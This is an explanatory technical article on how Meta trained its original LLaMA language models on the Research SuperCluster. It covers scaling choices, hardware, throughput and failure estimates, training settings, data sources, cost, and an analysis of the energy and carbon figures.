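# Training Meta's original LLaMA on the Research SuperCluster

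## The LLaMA models and the cluster that trained them

LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI, is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta trained them on its AI Research SuperCluster (RSC), a supercomputer that the company's research teams share. The largest model has 65 billion parameters and took about three weeks to train. Meta meant to give the models only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week the files were on BitTorrent, where anyone could download them.

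A language model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It can write whole pages by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. It computes its predictions from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by having the model predict the next token in existing text, measuring the error (the "loss"), and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Training on a trillion or more tokens produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run and modify the model.

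Most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they carry out thousands of these operations at once. Meta used Nvidia A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A single A100 would have taken more than a century to train the 65-billion-parameter model, so Meta spread the run over 2,048 of them.

### Four sizes

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied the release, gives the model sizes and token counts below. The last column shows tokens per parameter.

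| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 |
| LLaMA 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 |

Meta trained all four models on the same mixture of text. Two thirds of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and another 15% from C4, a cleaned dataset drawn from the same archive. Computer code, Wikipedia and books made up 4.5% each, and the rest came from scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The team used only publicly available data so that Meta could release the models. After filtering, the collection contained about 1.4 trillion tokens. Meta trained the two larger models on most of it once, and on Wikipedia and the books about twice.

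### Why Meta trained small models for longer

For some years developers had spent their growing budgets on larger models while the amount of training text stayed about the same. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested whether that was a good use of the money. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted a formula to the results:

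L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the error that remains however large the model and dataset are. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Training compute rises roughly with N times D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must reduce one to increase the other. They found that it is best to increase both at the same rate, doubling the tokens whenever the parameters double. In practice this comes to about 20 tokens per parameter.

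To check the result, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. The 20-to-1 ratio has been called the Chinchilla ratio ever since.

Touvron and colleagues accepted the finding but objected that the Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute and ignores inference, the computation needed to run the model. A model is trained once but run every time somebody uses it, and larger models need more computation for each token they produce. A developer who expects heavy use should therefore train a smaller model on more tokens than the rule recommends. In the paper's example, the rule recommends 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters, but Meta's 7B model was still improving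 after a trillion.

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the compute used for the 7B model (6.7 billion parameters, 1.0 trillion tokens) could instead have trained a model of about 18 billion parameters on about 370 billion tokens, following the Chinchilla split. By the fitted formula, that larger model should have performed somewhat better, but it would have needed about 2.7 times as much compute for every token it processed in use.

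The largest LLaMA, the 65B, is close to a Chinchilla-style model, so the policy of training small models for longer describes only the other three, the 7B most of all. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps data on AI models, puts the 65B at 22.4 tokens per parameter (it counts repeated text a little differently from the table above) against 20 for Chinchilla, and the two took nearly the same amount of training computation. A much longer run for the 65B would have meant repeating text, since the dataset held only 1.4 trillion tokens.

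Later work has mostly favoured Meta's approach. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds inference to the scaling formula and finds that the best choice moves towards smaller, longer-trained models as expected use, measured in tokens, approaches the size of the training data. In its experiments quality kept rising up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though the original Chinchilla fit overstated the gains from additional text in such extreme runs. Meta raised the ratio much further in LLaMA's successors. Epoch AI lists 286 tokens per parameter for the smallest Llama 2 and 214 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Among open-weight models, those whose weights anyone may download, the ratio has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

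### Results in 2023

Meta most heavily advertised the 13B model's lead over GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering the humanities, sciences and social sciences, LLaMA 13B scored 46.9 and GPT-3 43.9. LLaMA 13B also led on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which Touvron and colleagues give both models' scores, and it could run on a single GPU of the generation before the A100. However, GPT-3 was a weak baseline by then. It was nearly three years old, and Hoffmann and colleagues had already beaten it with Chinchilla and judged the large models of its period badly undertrained.

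The 65B did less well against newer models on MMLU, scoring 63.4 to Chinchilla's 67.5 and 69.3 for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The team suspected the cause was too few books and academic papers in the training data. LLaMA's came to 177 gigabytes, while the other developers had used up to two terabytes of books. On common-sense reasoning, the 65B scored higher than Chinchilla on all five tests for which the paper gives both scores. The paper's text says Chinchilla scored higher on one of these, BoolQ, but its table shows LLaMA ahead by 85.3 to 83.7. Gaps of a point or two mean little here, because the team had no access to Chinchilla or PaLM and copied the scores from their developers' papers.

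The original LLaMA models are now outdated. Epoch AI's *LLaMA-7B* page ranks the smallest model 237th of 248 and lists its MMLU score as 36%, compared with a best score of 88%.

### The Research SuperCluster

RSC was about a year old when LLaMA came out. Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022), posted on 24 January 2022, describes a first phase of 760 servers, or nodes, with eight A100 GPUs each, for a total of 6,080 GPUs. In Meta's early tests, RSC trained large language models three times as fast as the company's older systems, cutting the time for a model with tens of billions of parameters from nine weeks to three. Meta planned to expand RSC to 16,000 GPUs by the middle of 2022. It announced on 18 May 2023 that the cluster was complete, with 2,000 nodes and 16,000 GPUs (Meta, 2023).

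LLaMA was trained between these two dates, while Meta was still adding nodes. Hugging Face's *LLaMA Model Card*, a copy of Meta's own, dates the training to between December 2022 and February 2023. The 65B run used 2,048 GPUs, or 256 nodes. That was a third of the first phase and an eighth of the finished machine, so its share of the cluster at the time was somewhere between the two.

GPUs that train one model together constantly exchange results, so the network matters almost as much as the chips. RSC's nodes communicate over InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers, at 1,600 gigabits per second per node, or 200 for each GPU. The May 2023 post gives "16 Tb/s", ten times as much, but that is probably a mistake, since Meta's engineers repeated the lower figure in 2024. Meta designed the network so that all nodes can send at full speed at once without the upper switches becoming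 a bottleneck. The nodes are grouped into pods of 20, and traffic between pods passes through another layer of switches. The 65B run would have needed at least 13 pods.

The cluster had far more storage than LLaMA needed. The first phase had 231 petabytes, including cache, and the finished machine had over half an exabyte of bulk storage that could deliver up to 16 terabytes a second. Meta intended the storage for video and images, as well as data from its own platforms. LLaMA's entire training text took up less than five terabytes, which the finished system could in principle have read in a third of a second.

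Many projects share the cluster, and *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., October 2024) describes how Meta divides it among them. Researchers submit jobs to Slurm, a standard supercomputer scheduler. Each project has a maximum quota of GPUs, and Slurm orders the queue by a priority score that depends on the project's allocation and how long the job has waited, among other things. Once a job has run for two hours, Slurm may interrupt it to run another, and no job may run for more than seven days. A training run of several weeks is therefore a series of jobs, each resuming from the last saved copy of the model. The cluster receives about 7,200 jobs on an average day, most of them small. Jobs that use around 4,000 GPUs make up less than 1% of the total but take 12% of the computing time. Some of these rules may have been different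 when Meta trained LLaMA, before the paper was published.

Touvron and colleagues report the number and type of GPU but don't name the cluster. The main evidence that it was RSC is Meta's post of May 2023, which states "We used RSC to train LLaMA" and gives the same figure of 2,048 GPUs for the 65B model. In March 2024 Meta also credited RSC with an important role in developing both Llama and Llama 2. Kokolis and colleagues write in their paper on the cluster's reliability that Meta first used measures such as running time until failure to track the training of LLaMA. The LLaMA team also thanks two infrastructure engineers, Shubho Sengupta and Kalyan Saladi, who are both co-authors of the reliability paper. Sengupta also co-wrote the announcement of RSC. All of this evidence comes from Meta, but it comes from different teams over more than a year and is consistent.

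### The contest for computing time

LLaMA competed inside Meta with OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3. A mostly American team at FAIR, the company's Fundamental AI Research lab, released OPT-175B in 2022, while a FAIR team in Paris was developing LLaMA in the belief that a smaller model could match the large ones. In September 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that the teams had fought over computing resources. According to McKay's summary of the report, *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, the Paris team felt that it got too little compared with the OPT team, and the dispute went up the chain of command. Antoine Bordes, who led FAIR in Paris, resigned a week before the LLaMA announcement, overworked and burnt out. Meta later dropped OPT and assigned members of both teams to Llama 2.

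The Information relied on unnamed people with direct knowledge of the events, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Inside Meta's AI Drama* (2023). Joelle Pineau, then the head of FAIR, admitted on the record to "some tension" between the LLaMA team and others, and said that a group of leaders from different parts of the business settled the allocations about once a month. Neither McKay nor the Slashdot extract names RSC, so it is unclear how much of the quarrel concerned that machine.

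The LLaMA models were small, but training them still took many GPUs because they were trained on so many tokens. Touvron and colleagues estimate that the 65B model took about a quarter more GPU time than OPT-175B, which is nearly three times its size. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the paper's 14 authors had since left Meta, two of them to co-found the French AI company Mistral.

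## How the 65B model was trained in about 21 days

When Meta trained the 65B model, Touvron and colleagues report, their code processed about 380 tokens per second on each of 2,048 GPUs. The training time follows from that speed:

380 × 2,048 = 778,240 tokens per second

1.4 trillion ÷ 778,240 = 1.8 million seconds = 20.8 days

The team rounded this to 21 days. The speed is also rounded, and a difference of five tokens per second per GPU would change the training time by about a quarter of a day.

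A common approximation for the total computation is six operations per parameter per token, or C = 6ND, where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations belong to the prediction, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four belong to the backward pass, which traces the error back through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to it. For the 65B model:

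C = 6 × 65.2 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

Each GPU therefore carried out 6 × 65.2 billion × 380, or about 149 trillion, useful operations per second. Nvidia rates the A100 at a peak of 312 trillion for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, so utilisation was about 48%. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 49.46%, calculated from the same reported speed. The difference probably comes from the attention mechanism, which compares the tokens of a text with one another. The factor of six leaves out those comparisons, and adding them raises the estimate to between 49% and 50%.

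### How the team sped up training

Memory was the first obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 65B model take up 130 gigabytes, but an A100 holds only 80. Training also needs room for the gradients (the numbers used to decide which way to shift each parameter), the values the optimiser stores, and the intermediate results of every layer.

The team dealt with this partly through model parallelism, which splits the large tables of numbers inside each layer across several GPUs. Each GPU multiplies its own part, and the GPUs then combine their results. Sequence parallelism divides some of the remaining work by position in the text, so each GPU stores intermediate results for only some of the tokens.

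Attention also needs a lot of memory. The 65B model has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, and every head computes a score for how relevant each token is to each other token. For a passage of 2,048 tokens, the length Meta used, that makes about 21 billion scores, or 43 gigabytes at two bytes each. The team used an implementation from xformers, an open-source library, that never stores the full table of scores. It also skips the scores for later tokens, which a model may not use when predicting the next one.

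The LLaMA team used the freed memory to store more activations, the intermediate results from the prediction that the backward pass needs. Developers who are short of memory often discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them would have raised the computation from six operations per parameter per token to eight and, at the same hardware speed, extended the 65B run to almost 28 days. The team kept activations that take a lot of computation to produce, such as the outputs of the large matrix multiplications, and recomputed those that take less. PyTorch, the software framework they used, normally works out the backward pass automatically, but they wrote it by hand for the transformer layers to control what the GPUs stored.

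The last improvement was to overlap computation with communication between GPUs as far as possible. Groups of GPUs work on different pieces of text at the same time, and they have to add up their gradients before they can update the shared weights. GPUs are idle while they wait for this exchange, so the team had them send finished results over the network while they calculated the next ones.

Touvron and colleagues don't report how much time each change saved, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

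### Training settings

The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models since 2017, with three modifications taken from earlier models. It normalises the input of each sub-layer, which makes training more stable. It uses the SwiGLU activation function, as Google's PaLM did. It encodes each token's position by rotating the numbers that represent the token, a method called rotary embeddings.

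All four models trained on batches of 4 million tokens. The cluster updated the weights once after each batch, so the 65B run took about 350,000 updates, roughly one every five seconds. Each GPU's share of a batch was about 2,000 tokens.

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. A high rate speeds up learning but can make training unstable, especially at the start, when the weights are still random. The team therefore raised the rate gradually over the first 2,000 updates, which took about three hours for the 65B model. It peaked at 1.5 × 10^-4 for the two larger models and at twice that for the two smaller ones. It then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. For the 65B model:

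rate = 1.5 × 10^-5 + ½ × (1.5 × 10^-4 − 1.5 × 10^-5) × (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the number of updates since the end of the warm-up, and T is the total number of updates after the warm-up. The rate falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again at the end. Because the formula depends on T, the team had to set the length of the run before it began.

The optimiser, AdamW, keeps running averages of each parameter's past gradients and uses them to adjust the size of each step. The team also shrank the weights slightly at every update ("weight decay", set to 0.1) and capped the overall size of the gradient at 1.0 so that one unusual batch could not disrupt training. They tested the models on question answering and common-sense reasoning during training, and most scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The exceptions were SIQA, which covers social situations, and WinoGrande. SIQA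 scores varied so much that the team doubted the test's reliability, and the 33B and 65B models scored about the same on WinoGrande throughout.

### The training text

Each batch was drawn from seven sources in fixed proportions. The table gives each source's share and file size, as listed by Touvron and colleagues, and the number of tokens that share represents out of the 1.4 trillion total.

| Source | Share | Tokens in the 65B run | Passes over the text | Size on disk |
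|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 67% | 938 billion | 1.10 | 3.3 TB |
| C4 | 15% | 210 billion | 1.06 | 783 GB |
| Computer code from GitHub | 4.5% | 63 billion | 0.64 | 328 GB |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 63 billion | 2.45 | 83 GB |
| Books | 4.5% | 63 billion | 2.23 | 85 GB |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% | 35 billion | 1.06 | 92 GB |
| Stack Exchange | 2% | 28 billion | 1.03 | 78 GB |

The sampling proportions gave Wikipedia and books more weight than their size alone would have, and training left out about a third of the available code.

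Common Crawl needed the most cleaning. The team took five snapshots of the web from 2017 to 2020, removed duplicate lines and pages that weren't in English, and filtered out low-quality text with a simple statistical language model. They also trained a classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from pages picked at random, and threw out those that didn't resemble references. The team also included C4, a web dataset filtered with rules of thumb such as whether a page contains punctuation, because mixing differently processed web text had improved results in early experiments.

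Meta kept only code from projects under three permissive licences. The Wikipedia text covers 20 languages, all in Latin or Cyrillic script. The Stack Exchange text comes from the network's 28 largest sites, with the best-rated answers first. The tokeniser splits every number into single digits.

According to Van der Sar's *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset*, this "publicly available" text included part of Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a private file-sharing site, and Meta admitted in early 2024 that it had trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 on portions of it. In Kadrey v. Meta, a lawsuit brought by authors, a federal judge ruled on 25 June 2025 that training Llama on their books was fair use. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) says the record before the judge contained no evidence of market harm. In October 2026, the main open issue was Meta's downloading of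 pirated books over BitTorrent.

### GPU-hours and cost

Touvron and colleagues give the GPU-hours for all four models. The other columns are calculated from those figures, the token counts and a price of $2 per A100-hour quoted in March 2023.

| Model | GPU-hours | Tokens per second per GPU | Utilisation | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 82,432 | 3,370 | 43% | $165,000 |
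| LLaMA 13B | 135,168 | 2,055 | 51% | $270,000 |
| LLaMA 33B | 530,432 | 733 | 46% | $1.06 million |
| LLaMA 65B | 1,022,362 | 380 | 48% | $2.04 million |

The GPU-hours figure for the 65B model equals 2,048 GPUs running for exactly 20.8 days, to the nearest GPU-hour. Logged usage would be unlikely to match that duration so closely, so Meta probably calculated the figure from the throughput, in which case it leaves out restarts and other lost time. Touvron and colleagues don't explain where the GPU-hours come from, but their treatment of OPT-175B supports this inference. They state that they assumed 34 days on 992 GPUs for that model, which gives exactly the 809,472 GPU-hours in their table. The figures for the 13B and 33B models also look like rounded durations. They come to 66 and 259 hours on 2,048 GPUs, though the team doesn't state how many GPUs it used for either.

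The four final runs, which produced the released models, took a total of 1.77 million GPU-hours. Renting that much computing time would have cost about $3.5 million, though Meta owned its GPUs, so this is a market price and not what the company spent. The team estimates that it used 2,048 GPUs for about five months in all. If those GPUs ran the whole time, the total was about 7.5 million GPU-hours, or $15 million at the same price, excluding salaries and data preparation.

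### Interruptions and restarts

A run on 256 nodes stops when any one of them fails, because every GPU has to wait for results from the others. In a study of RSC's reliability, Kokolis and colleagues counted 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days among jobs that used more than 128 GPUs. The 65B run used 256 nodes for 20.8 days, or about 5,300 node-days, so at that rate it would have been interrupted about 35 times, or once every 14 hours.

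The data come from 11 months in 2023 and 2024, after Meta had trained LLaMA, and the failure rate varied widely within that period. The 65B run would have had 13 interruptions at the lowest rate, about 2.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, and 93 at the highest, about 17.5. The cluster may well have been less reliable when LLaMA ran on it, because Meta was still expanding it and only later added automatic health checks and a method for finding "lemon" nodes, which fail repeatedly without an obvious cause. Removing the lemon nodes cut the failure rate of jobs with 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. These estimates also include only infrastructure failures. A bug in the training code or a sudden jump in the loss can stop a run too, and the LLaMA team thanks three colleagues for help with training stability.

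Kokolis and colleagues also write that jobs with 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours before a failure, but their rate of 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days implies 29 hours. If 7.9 hours is right, a job twice as large would have failed about every four hours, or about 126 times in 20.8 days. The lower estimate, based on the rate of 6.5, seems more plausible because the same text puts the interval for jobs with around 4,000 GPUs at about 10 hours, and larger jobs should fail more often. The projected interval of 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs does follow from the rate of 6.5.

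An interruption doesn't destroy the run, because the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimiser's records, to storage. After a failure, the scheduler takes the faulty node out of service and starts the job again on healthy ones, and training resumes from the last checkpoint. Large jobs on RSC typically save one every hour, so a failure wastes half an hour of work on average, plus the time it takes to restart. Saving also takes time. For long jobs with high priority, Kokolis and colleagues estimate the share of time that goes into useful training as:

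productive share ≈ (1 − n × r × (u + c/2)) / (1 + w/c)

Here n is the number of nodes, r the failure rate per node, u the time needed to restart, c the interval between checkpoints and w the time needed to write one. With 256 nodes, 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, hourly checkpoints, and five minutes each to restart and to write a checkpoint, the formula puts the share of time spent computing at about 89%. The 20.8 days of computing would then have taken about 23.5 days. Writing checkpoints accounts for more of the lost time than failures do, so a longer interval would have been better, but the formula's optimum of about 93 minutes would save only a few hours over the whole run. Kokolis and colleagues estimate a similar share, about 90%, for actual runs of two days or more on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs.

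RSC limited jobs to seven days, so even a run without failures would have had to stop and restart. A 20.8-day run just fits into three jobs, and a 23.5-day run needs four. These planned stops lose little work if the program saves a checkpoint shortly before the limit.

If RSC ran in early 2023 as it did later, "about 21 days" counts only computing time, and training took two or three days longer in total. The dates on the model card, December 2022 to February 2023, are consistent with either duration.

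### Larger runs since 2023

Meta soon trained much larger models. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the formula used above, training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 69 times as much as the 65B model. At the speed of the LLaMA run, 2,048 A100s would have needed almost four years to train it.

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a later New York Times figure about twice as high, nearly 10^27 calculations, for OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-6 Astra. That is about 1,800 times the compute used for LLaMA 65B, and it would have taken Meta's 2,048 GPUs a century. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling the GPT-6 Astra run the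 company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. Those chips are also two generations newer than Meta's A100s.

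## What the energy and carbon figures measure

Touvron and colleagues estimate that training the 65B model used 449 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity and emitted 173 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (tCO2eq), a unit that converts other greenhouse gases to the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. They didn't meter the cluster. They calculated both figures from the GPU-hours:

energy = GPU-hours × 400 W × PUE

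emissions = energy × 0.385 kg CO2eq per kWh

The 400 watts are the maximum power for which Nvidia rates the A100. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The team set it at 1.1, so cooling and other overheads add 10%. The last factor, 0.385, is the average for electricity in the United States. For the 65B model:

1,022,362 × 0.4 kW × 1.1 = 449,839 kWh

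449.8 MWh × 0.385 = 173 tCO2eq

The table gives the paper's results for all four models. The last column and the totals are calculated from the GPU-hours.

| Model | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tCO2eq) | MWh per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 36 | 14 | 36 |
| LLaMA 13B | 59 | 23 | 59 |
| LLaMA 33B | 233 | 90 | 167 |
| LLaMA 65B | 449 | 173 | 321 |
| All four | 779 | 300 | |

### Rated and measured power

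The formula overestimates energy use by assuming that every GPU draws its maximum power all the time, but underestimates it by leaving out the power drawn by CPUs, memory, network switches and storage. A PUE of 1.1 doesn't cover this equipment, because PUE describes the power a building uses beyond that of all its computing equipment.

The first error, counting each A100 at its full rated 400 watts, is modest. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) logged GPU power several times a second while the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its OLMo models on Nvidia H100s, the generation after the A100. The chips drew just over 600 of their rated 700 watts while computing, and little more than 100 while the program saved a checkpoint. If A100s draw a similar share of their rated power, the 400-watt figure overstates the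 GPUs' own consumption by roughly 15%.

The best evidence on the second error comes from Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer whose operator meters whole sections of the machine. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that Jean Zay's H100 section uses 8,512 MWh a year for computing and storage and delivers about 11.39 million GPU-hours. That is 747 watts for each GPU in use, 7% above the chip's rating, although the chips themselves run below it. With the same ratio of power to chip rating, the 65B run would have used 480 MWh at a PUE of 1.1, or 528 MWh at Jean Zay's PUE of 1.21.

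Measurements from an older section of the same machine give almost the same result. The BigScience research collaboration used it in 2022 to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, measured the power draw of the machine's A100 section. With the servers off, the network, cooling and other infrastructure drew 27 kilowatts. Idle servers added 64 kilowatts and training added another 109, for a total of 200. Over the 2,820 hours of training implied by BLOOM's GPU-hours, that comes to 564 MWh, nearly a fifth more than the 475 MWh that Touvron and colleagues calculated for BLOOM with their formula.

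Luccioni and colleagues give a higher total of about 690 MWh, but they seem to count some electricity twice. They calculate 433 MWh for the training itself by multiplying GPU-hours by 400 watts, as the LLaMA paper does, and then add the measured consumption of the idle machine. The GPU's 400-watt rating already includes the power it draws when idle.

The paper's 449 MWh is therefore a reasonable estimate, though probably somewhat low. If RSC resembled Jean Zay, the real figure was 7% to 18% higher, plus whatever the cluster used during restarts. Reports still commonly multiply GPU-hours by an assumed power draw. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of Swiss open models, uses 560 watts per chip module.

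### The choice of grid

The emissions figure depends heavily on where the electricity comes from. Touvron and colleagues cite the carbon intensity of the grids used to train BLOOM and Meta's earlier OPT-175B. The table shows emissions for all three models at each of the three carbon intensities, calculated from the paper's energy figures.

| Model | Energy (MWh) | US average, 0.385 | OPT's grid, 0.231 | BLOOM's grid, 0.057 |
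|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 449 | 173 t | 104 t | 26 t |
| OPT-175B | 356 | 137 t | 82 t | 20 t |
| BLOOM | 475 | 183 t | 110 t | 27 t |

The 65B run would have emitted about 26 tonnes on France's low-carbon grid, less than a sixth of the published figure. Ai2 trained two versions of its first 7-billion-parameter model in different places. One used 149 MWh on a machine that runs entirely on hydroelectric power, and Morrison and colleagues count its emissions as zero. The other used 114 MWh and emitted 70 tonnes.

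Touvron and colleagues used a single grid to compare what the models would have emitted in the same data centre, so that a developer with clean electricity wouldn't appear to have an efficient model. BLOOM has the highest emissions of the three on a common grid, but its 27 tonnes on its own grid are well below OPT's 82. Because the 173-tonne figure assumes the common grid, it doesn't estimate what RSC's electricity emitted. That estimate would require the carbon intensity of the grid that supplies RSC, which the paper leaves out.

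Outsiders' estimates of a model's carbon footprint can be far off when they have to guess which grid supplied the electricity. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which estimates footprints for many models from incomplete data, puts BLOOM's at 220 tonnes, while published estimates range from 50 to 80. It attributes the difference to its assumptions about the location and the electricity mix.

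Companies can also reduce their reported emissions without changing the grid. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the data centre's local grid. Market-based accounting uses the electricity that the company has contracted for, so a company that buys enough renewable power or certificates can report zero emissions even if gas plants supply the data centre at night. With offsets, a company pays for reductions elsewhere and subtracts them from its own emissions. Luccioni and colleagues leave offsets out of their figures for BLOOM, and the LLaMA formula has no deduction for offsets or renewable energy purchases. The LLaMA formula is therefore closer to location-based accounting, but it uses a national average instead of the local grid's.

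### Uneven training times

The comparison with OPT and BLOOM also understates OPT's energy use, and assuming a common grid doesn't correct this. The LLaMA team assumed that OPT trained for 34 days, about how long the run would have taken at full speed without interruptions. But *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes about two months of training, with at least 35 manual restarts, an estimated more than 70 automatic restarts, and over 100 machines replaced. If all of OPT's 992 GPUs had drawn full power for 60 days, the formula would give 629 MWh and 242 tonnes, more than for the 65B LLaMA. The true figure lies between the 34-day and 60-day estimates, since GPUs draw less power while they wait for repairs.

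OPT's published footprint of 75 tonnes appears to be calculated for the same ideal run. It equals the emissions from running OPT's GPUs for 34 days at 400 watts each on OPT's grid, without applying PUE. The OPT team confirmed to Luccioni and colleagues that it had left PUE out.

The 65B LLaMA's GPU-hours probably exclude lost time too, so OPT and LLaMA can be compared as runs without interruptions. BLOOM's GPU-hours are within 1% of what 384 GPUs would accumulate over the full 118 days of training, so they seem to include most interruptions and aren't comparable with the other two. This difference in counting may partly explain why BLOOM is at the top of the table.

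### Hardware and water

The LLaMA paper's carbon figures leave out the emissions from making the GPUs, servers and cooling equipment. Later studies spread these emissions over the equipment's expected working hours. Luccioni and colleagues estimate about 10 grams of CO2eq per GPU-hour, and Morrison and colleagues about 13. Léobet and colleagues, who also include storage, cooling and the power supply, estimate about 17. At these rates, manufacturing would add 11 to 17 tonnes to the 65B run's 173 tonnes, an increase of 6% to 10%.

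On a clean grid, the same hardware accounts for a much larger share of the footprint. Léobet and colleagues attribute 46% of the annual footprint of Jean Zay's H100 section to manufacturing and related sources such as leaking refrigerant, and 54% to electricity. These estimates are rough. Luccioni and colleagues had no figure from Nvidia and assumed 150 kg of CO2e per GPU, while Morrison and colleagues reused their numbers and assumed a lifetime of four years. Léobet and colleagues took 164 kg of CO2e per H100 from Nvidia's own footprint report, which covers only part of the production chain, and assumed the computing equipment would last ten years.

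Touvron and colleagues don't estimate water use. Power plants evaporate water to generate electricity, and many data centres evaporate more for cooling. Morrison and colleagues use 1.29 litres per kWh for the power supply of Ai2's cluster in Texas and 3.10 for the one in Iowa. At those rates, generating the electricity for the 65B run would have consumed between 580 and 1,400 cubic metres of water, not counting any water used for cooling on site.

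### The development total

The figures so far cover only the final runs. Touvron and colleagues estimate that the "approximately 5 months" of development on 2,048 GPUs used 2,638 MWh and emitted 1,015 tCO2eq. The four final runs account for about 30% of each total and would have occupied all 2,048 GPUs for 36 days.

The paper's training time of five months doesn't match its energy figure of 2,638 MWh. By the paper's formula, 2,048 GPUs draw 901 kilowatts, and at that rate they would use 2,638 MWh in 122 days, or about four months. Five full months would use about 3,290 MWh and emit about 1,270 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

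The GPUs may have been in use for only four months, if the team rounded up or counted from the start of the project. Or the team may have reserved them for five months and assumed that they ran 80% of the time, which also comes to 122 days. The paper doesn't explain the calculation, so the development total could be a quarter higher than stated.

Either way, the share that went into experiments is plausible. The table compares LLaMA with three other projects whose developers report both figures.

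| Project | Final runs (MWh) | Whole project (MWh) | Final runs as share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 779 | 2,638 | 30% |
| BLOOM | 433 | 1,163 | 37% |
| Ai2's OLMo models | 913 | 1,372 | 67% |
| Apertus 1.5 | 1,100 | 5,000 | 22% |

The projects differ in what they count. Ai2 counts some unreleased models among its final runs, and the Apertus figure covers only the runs that its developers logged. For OPT, Zhang and colleagues estimate that experiments, baselines and downtime roughly doubled the total. Meta wrote in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that research and development can take ten times the resources of the final run.

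A standard multiplier therefore cannot replace a count of actual GPU use. Meta had made such a count before LLaMA, in *No Language Left Behind* (2022), its paper on a translation model. That paper criticises the habit of doubling the largest run's footprint to estimate the total, and itemises every step that used GPUs. The LLaMA paper gives a single total, with no breakdown of the experiments behind it.

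### Later models

Meta kept the same basic method for Llama 2 and Llama 3. According to Morrison and colleagues, Meta assumed for all three generations that GPUs draw full power throughout, and it left out water use and model development. The carbon intensity it used for the grid changed each time, from a US average for LLaMA to an unspecified factor for Llama 2 and a regional one for Llama 3.

Emissions from training Meta's small models rose steeply. Training emitted 14 tonnes for the smallest LLaMA, 31 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 420 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is more than for all four original LLaMA models combined. The main reason is that Meta increased the training text for its small models from one trillion tokens to two trillion and then to about 15 trillion.

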